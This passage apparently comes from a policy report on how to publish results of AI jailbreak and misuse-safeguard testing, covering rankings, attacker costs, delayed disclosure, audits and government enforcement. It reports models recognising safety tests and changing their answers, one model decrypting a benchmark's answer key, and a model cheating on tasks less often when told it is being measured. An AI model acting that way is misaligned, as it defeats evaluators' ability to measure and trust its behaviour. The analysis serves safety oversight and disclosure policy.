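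The settings used in a test also matter. F5's board lists "Claude Fable 5.1 Max Effort" and "Grok 4.7 High", but customers who pay for less computation may get different behaviour. The tester can repeat part of the test at the default and cheapest settings.

#### Models that recognise a test

In December 2026 OpenAI said that its newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give the answers evaluators expect instead of behaving as it would in ordinary use. OpenAI therefore also monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses other AI agents to look for misbehaviour.

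Other developers' models do this too. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, scored Kimi K2.6 at 60% for recognising tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) adds that Chinese models rose from near zero to close to the level of American models within a few months.

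The developer may not have intended any of this, unlike a carmaker that reinforces one side of a car. OpenAI found that its o3 and later models came to reason more about their situation, such as whether a scenario was a test, during training meant to improve their capabilities. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to search the web for answers but recognised the public benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. That benchmark tested capability rather than safeguards, but the case shows what a model can do once it has identified a test.

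For misuse safeguards, a model's ability to recognize a test is a problem only if it can tell the tester from a criminal. If it treats both as attackers and refuses both, the safeguard is working. In MLCommons' benchmark, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better under attack than on plain requests, possibly because they recognized the test. FAR.AI's attacks almost completely defeated the same DeepSeek model's safeguards, so it evidently doesn't refuse everything that looks like an attack.

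Two recent experiments measured how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, although both concern agents doing tasks for honest users. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas gaming would have made them do better. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially. They improved when the stated purpose was correct and apparently worsened when it was wrong.

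peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect from one added sentence. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference, with 57% before and 53% after. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding, but the sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the results may be compatible. The result comes from a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

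The same design would work for a safeguard score. The tester sends each harmful request twice, once with an added sentence labelling it a test of misuse safeguards. If the model refuses the labelled version much more often, the label is changing its behaviour, and its score may be too high if it also recognises unlabelled tests. The tester can then make the unlabelled requests more realistic, because inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal that a request is a test. If refusals fall as realism rises, the original score was too high. Only the developer can compare test results with the model's responses to similar requests from real users, and OpenAI says it has begun to track that gap for its agents.

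### How fast each product can be repaired

| Product | Time to a repair | Units already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Car | About a model year for an added part, several years for a redesign | Keep the weakness unless the maker recalls them |
| Bank | Six months to raise capital under the American rules of 2009 | The repair covers the whole bank |
| Hosted AI model | Sometimes days or weeks for a filter, much longer for layered defences | Every user gets the repair at once |
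| Open-weight AI model | The next release | Downloaded copies keep the weakness |

A hosted model is the easiest of these to repair because the developer controls every copy. But most quick repairs are narrow, such as blocking one family of attacks. According to FAR.AI, the most robust safeguards in its ranking took more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. If the next test includes no new attacks, a developer with a low score can therefore improve it within weeks while its safeguards are still a year behind. A developer can also fix a problem before release. FAR.AI mentions one laboratory that delayed a launch until stronger biological and cyber safeguards were ready.

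Developers can undo a repair just as quickly. A carmaker can't remove reinforcement from cars it has already sold, but a developer can loosen a filter the day after a test, perhaps because honest customers complained about refusals. Safeguard scores therefore go out of date much faster than crash ratings. FAR.AI published about two weeks after its tests. GAO's results became public roughly half a year after its investigators did the work, and by then all four companies could have strengthened or weakened their safeguards.

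After a weakness in an open-weight model is published, the developer can't repair the copies people already have. DeepSeek could fix its own service and its next model, but anyone who has downloaded V4-Pro can keep using the old version and the jailbreak that works on it.

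## Choosing what to publish about AI safeguards, when and to whom

Attackers can read a score as soon as it is published, but a developer may need days or weeks to repair a hosted model. This delay underlies two objections to a public ranking, that it directs attackers to the weakest model and that it reveals how the defences work. A third objection is that it penalises developers who allow testing while their rivals avoid it. How serious each objection is depends mostly on how much detail the publisher releases and whether the developer can still repair the model.

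### How much a ranking saves an attacker

The first objection is that adversaries can also learn which systems are vulnerable from results meant to help developers. Maple and colleagues raise it, although they publish grades for named models themselves. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives the best reply, which is that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others anyway. FAR.AI's cost figures give a rough idea of how much a ranking would save such an attacker.

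Suppose that finding a jailbreak costs exactly $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were FAR.AI's averages, and that the attacker needs only one. The attacker gives up on any model after spending $300, so Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each waste $300. Without a ranking, the attacker tries the four models in random order. Each of the two strong models has a one-in-three chance of coming before both weak ones, so the attacker wastes $300 on two thirds of a model on average. The first weak model is equally likely to be either of the two. Expected spending in dollars is therefore

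$$\frac{2}{3}\times 300+\frac{58+278}{2}=200+168=368$$

With a ranking, the attacker goes straight to Grok 4.5 and spends $58. This saves about $310, which is too little to matter to anyone planning a serious attack.

The example assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit, learns nothing from one model that helps with the next, finds all four models equally useful, and never has an account closed. The $300 limit matters a lot. An attacker who persisted with each strong model up to $14,200, FAR.AI's lower bound, would spend about $9,600 on average. A sensible attacker would instead spend a dollar on each model in turn, and would break Grok 4.5 after spending 4 × $58 = $232 in total. So if costs are fixed, a ranking of four models cuts a sensible attacker's spending to a quarter at best.

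A saving of that size matters more when probing is expensive. If the weakest model cost $58,000 to break, the same search would cost $232,000, and the ranking would save $174,000. A ranking also lowers the risk of getting caught. FAR.AI describes the search as a race in which an attacker's probing may alert security staff, and a ranking reduces the probing needed. Publishers should therefore become more careful about naming the weakest model as safeguards improve.

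The ranking can also raise attackers' costs if it leads to a repair. In the example, it starts to do more good than harm once the model that is cheapest to break costs more than attackers would have spent without a ranking, which is somewhere between $232 and $368. Raising Grok 4.5 from $58 to that level seems a modest demand given what two other developers had already achieved, but it is uncertain whether the ranking would cause the repair.

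### What the results reveal about the defences

Maple and colleagues also raise the second objection, that publishing exact prompts and reusable templates would make misuse easier and let developers train against them without improving their safeguards in general. This objection applies to publishing the test, and a publisher can release the results while keeping the test private, as bank supervisors did for years. MLCommons and FAR.AI both leave attack details out of their public reports, and MLCommons proposes telling developers only in general terms how a safeguard failed.

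Deciding how finely to divide the results is harder. Some attackers learn more from a score for chemical weapons alone than from an overall score. FAR.AI and Gray Swan publish results for named models on chemical and biological misuse. MLCommons does not, and for weapons that kill indiscriminately it expects never to publish anything more detailed than totals across all the systems it tests.

MLCommons treats every release as irreversible and judges it by the worst realistic harm, not the typical one. For each kind of harm, it considers the following:

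- how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be
- whether the content has any lawful use
- whether attackers mainly lack information or materials
- how skilled the likely attackers are

Weapons look especially dangerous on this test because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and a lack of specialised knowledge is a large part of what holds attackers back. MLCommons came close to the opposite conclusion for child sexual exploitation. Child-safety experts advised it that results for each system would help organisations that respond to such abuse, so it expects to publish those results once it can attach margins of error.

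FAR.AI and MLCommons may disagree over weapons partly because they tested different kinds of models. FAR.AI ranked hosted models, which their developers can repair, while all eight systems in MLCommons' benchmark are open-weight. For hosted models, a breakdown by domain seems worth publishing. Regulators need to know that biology is better protected than explosives, and attackers could learn most of the same information by spending a few hundred dollars on probing. MLCommons' caution makes more sense for a capable open-weight model, because the information stays useful to attackers for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model.

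### Whether testing penalises developers who allow it

Anthropic had good reason to complain in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and three days after the model's release the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from accessing it. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone for nearly three weeks.

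According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If so, the government withdrew one developer's product for behaviour that its competitors' products also allowed. Anthropic wants regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

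The government gave a different account. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that Amodei had refused. Both accounts could be largely true, since Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was not serious.

The best reply to the objection is that the unfairness came from judging one model alone, which a ranking avoids. In FAR.AI's tests a few weeks later, Fable 5 was one of two models without a universal jailbreak. With a ranking in June, officials could have seen that they were acting against one of the better-defended models. A publisher can also choose the models itself and test them through services anyone can buy, as FAR.AI does, so a developer can't escape a bad score by refusing to cooperate.

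This reply does not cover tests that need access from the developer. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out that developers like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting that a universal jailbreak worked hurts them. They also cite legal scholars who warned that a developer may avoid documenting risks because the record could later help victims prove negligence. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many developers, so he knows the problem firsthand but also has an interest in the solution.

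A publisher can reduce the penalty for cooperating by ranking every model using only findings from public access and reporting findings from special access separately. Granting special access then can't lower a developer's rank. The separate report might still embarrass the developer, so some developers will probably refuse access anyway.

### Protection depends on the weakest capable model

An attacker who can choose among models will use the one that is easiest to break, so the average strength of safeguards is a poor measure of how well the public is protected. In FAR.AI's figures, for example, the average cost over all four models is $7,184 if the $14,200 lower bound is treated as the actual cost for each of the two strongest.

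If Google raised Gemini 3.1 Pro to $14,200 as well, the average would rise by 48%, to about $10,700, but an attacker who knew the ranking would still pay $58. If xAI instead raised Grok 4.5 to Gemini's current $278, the average would rise by only $55, but that attacker would pay nearly five times as much. A programme's average score may therefore rise without any gain in protection.

The model with the weakest safeguards matters only if it is capable enough to help someone cause serious harm. A small model that answers every question about weapons but gets the answers wrong poses little threat. A publisher should therefore put a measure of capability beside each safeguard score, so that readers can find the lowest score among the models that could do real damage.

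Anthropic used similar reasoning in a draft scale, published in July, for grading the severity of individual jailbreaks. The scale has five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other AI models. A jailbreak that takes the attacker no further goes straight into the lowest band. Anthropic illustrates this with a well-known software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw would have been serious before anyone knew about it, but the same behaviour would be rated CJS-0 today.

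That is a sensible way for one developer to decide what to fix first. But across the market, it means one poorly defended model lowers the severity of the same jailbreak in every other model. Each developer can then reasonably give the fix low priority, even though attackers lose the capability only if every developer fixes the jailbreak.

Open-weight models make this problem worse. The UK AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models are now four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Even if a closed model's safeguards hold perfectly, they may keep a given cyber capability from attackers for only about half a year before a downloadable model offers it. That delay is still valuable because defenders can use it to fix software. Nobody can recall downloaded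 copies, so the last chance to protect every copy is before release.

### Five ways to release a result

The table compares a publisher's main options. The last column gives the attacker's expected spending in the four-model example, with the same random order and $300 limit.

| What the publisher releases | Buyers | Developers | Regulators | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | Can compare all the models | Every improvement can show | See the size of the gaps | Know the weakest model: $58 |
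| Pass or fail against a floor | Know which models to avoid | Must reach the floor, but gain nothing by going further | Get a rule for contracts or law | Know which models fail: $168 |
| Coarse grades | Can compare groups of models | Gain only by crossing a boundary | Can set a minimum grade | $58 or $168, depending on whether the two weak models share a grade |
| Results after repair | Learn how quickly each developer repairs | Can repair before the publicity | Get early warning if the publisher tells them | Learn little about current weaknesses: $368 |
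| Results for governments or auditors only | Learn nothing without a public summary | Face pressure only in private | Get full details | Learn nothing: $368 |

A pass-or-fail floor suits the current evidence because it doesn't require ranking the strongest models, and FAR.AI's test can't separate the top two. It also draws attention to the weakest models, which determine how well the market is protected. FAR.AI built its floor from defences that other developers already use, so a developer that fails can't easily argue that the standard is impossible to meet. But a floor gives developers no reason to exceed it, so the publisher has to keep raising it.

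The case for coarse grades is weaker for AI safeguards than for banks. Grouping weak banks with strong ones can keep the weak ones funded through a panic, but nobody needs to keep a poorly protected model in use. Coarse grades can also hide differences that matter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment in its summer index. FAR.AI's ranking, published in the same month, showed a wide gap between Google's safeguards and those of the other two companies. The index does not score safeguards, but a buyer who saw only the C+ could easily think the three companies' models were equally well protected.

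### Waiting until the developer has repaired the model

Software security has a long-standing practice of delayed publication. Since 1988, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute has taken reports of flaws, arranged repairs with every affected company, and supported publication once the fixes were out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearing house for jailbreaks. It would alert all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, allow a limited period for repair, and then help the researcher publish. It would also report how long each model's developer took to fix the flaw.

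Current practice is too far from this. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay researchers for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but require them to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is much more open. Anyone can submit one without signing such an agreement, arrange a publication date with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers.

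A delay in publication also needs a deadline. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. If publication had to wait for a fix, a developer could keep a bad result secret by doing nothing. When the deadline passes, the publisher can release the score and say that the developer has not confirmed a fix, while withholding the attack.

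Waiting for repairs before publishing works less well for a whole ranking, because by the time every developer had finished, the scores would describe safeguards no longer in use. Timm and colleagues gave the companies the unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors and start repairs, then published the scores from the original tests. Google had at most about four weeks between FAR.AI's tests and the launch, and xAI had about two for Grok 4.5. That may be enough time to block one attack, but not to build layered defences. The short notice is defensible mainly because the public version left out how to carry out the attacks.

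Flaws in an open-weight model may not be fixable after release. The publisher can still delay publication to give the developer time to fix the next release and defenders time to prepare, but it needs to base the end date on how long those tasks will take.

### Results that only governments or auditors see

In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing frontier models and decided not to publish it. Before releasing a model, companies can voluntarily let the government review its cyber capabilities for up to 30 days. The framework at first exempted open-weight models, but the Center for AI Safety's newsletter describes a later plan to include them once they reach frontier capability. Including them would matter a lot, because only a review before release could lead to a fix in every copy of an open-weight model.

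Both supporters and opponents of regulation objected to the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that the government might have good reason to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works, as Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that a rulebook restrains companies only if outsiders know the rules. This criticism seems right, because knowing who takes the test, what happens after a failure and how a company can appeal would help an attacker very little, whereas the test items might help a lot.

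Private access can change an evaluator's conclusions. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a section on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) in Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring. Private evidence could easily change conclusions about misuse safeguards too, although this review did not cover them.

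The terms of such a review matter as much as the access. Anthropic had the right to veto this one or redact any part of it. METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed, but outsiders would probably never have heard about a veto. The terms for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, were better in that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted non-public information and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR also published a disagreement, judging it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A safeguard evaluator who accepts confidentiality should ask for at least the same right of disclosure.

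Even a justified redaction can remove more than necessary. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic removed an entire incident from its public risk report. In comments on the report, Anthropic's model Claude rated that incident among the most informative about alignment and argued that an abstracted version could have stayed in. The event in the headline is another reason to have auditors, because an outside test of the service customers use would probably not have shown that filters were off for contractors.

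#### Stating how much an auditor could verify

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavier reliance on information from the company, mostly about particular systems | The best current practice, proposed as a baseline for frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
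| 3 | Fewer assumptions that the auditor takes for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Under the proposal, the public would get a summary or redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full version. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds, and would expire automatically when those conditions change. Automatic expiry would suit safeguards well, since a developer can change a filter overnight.

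An assurance level shows how thoroughly a model's safeguards were inspected, not how good they are. Auditors can conclude from a level 2 audit that the safeguards are poor, and a model can do well in a public ranking without any audit. A publisher that shows both an assurance level and a safeguard score should label them separately so that buyers don't mistake a thorough inspection for a good result.

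### Who can compel a repair

A publisher can embarrass a developer but can't order it to do anything. The US government showed in June that it can come close to ordering a repair. Its export controls on Fable 5 did not specify one, but Anthropic worked with officials on a new filter, and the government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

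The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. It is a flawed precedent for repairing safeguards. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, and no public standard defined how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify such an order. The order may also have protected very little. Claude Opus 4.8 could produce the same demonstration but stayed available throughout, and it now handles the requests that Fable 5's filter blocks.

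The European Union has more regular powers under its AI Act, which it began enforcing in August, as Transformer noted. The Next Web reported that month that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that could lose the European market would have a strong reason to repair a hosted model, but the Commission has not had these powers long enough to show how it will use them.

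Laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks put less direct pressure on them. The Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. A company can follow a vague framework without fixing much. A publisher can make such a law more useful by testing for the specific protections a developer has promised, so that a regulator can see when the developer hasn't provided them.

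Voluntary commitments go further, at least as written. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and a chance to test each new safeguard independently. It also said it would start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common severity score and a shared response plan.

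Only one company has made these promises, and they give outsiders no way to enforce a deadline. The White House framework is also officially voluntary. But a company that has seen the government withdraw a rival's model may not feel free to refuse, so officials may get repairs without formal power to order them.

A government can require tests before a developer releases an open-weight model's weights, or restrict companies that host the model, but neither measure controls copies that people have already downloaded. The government may also not be able to require tests if the developer is abroad.
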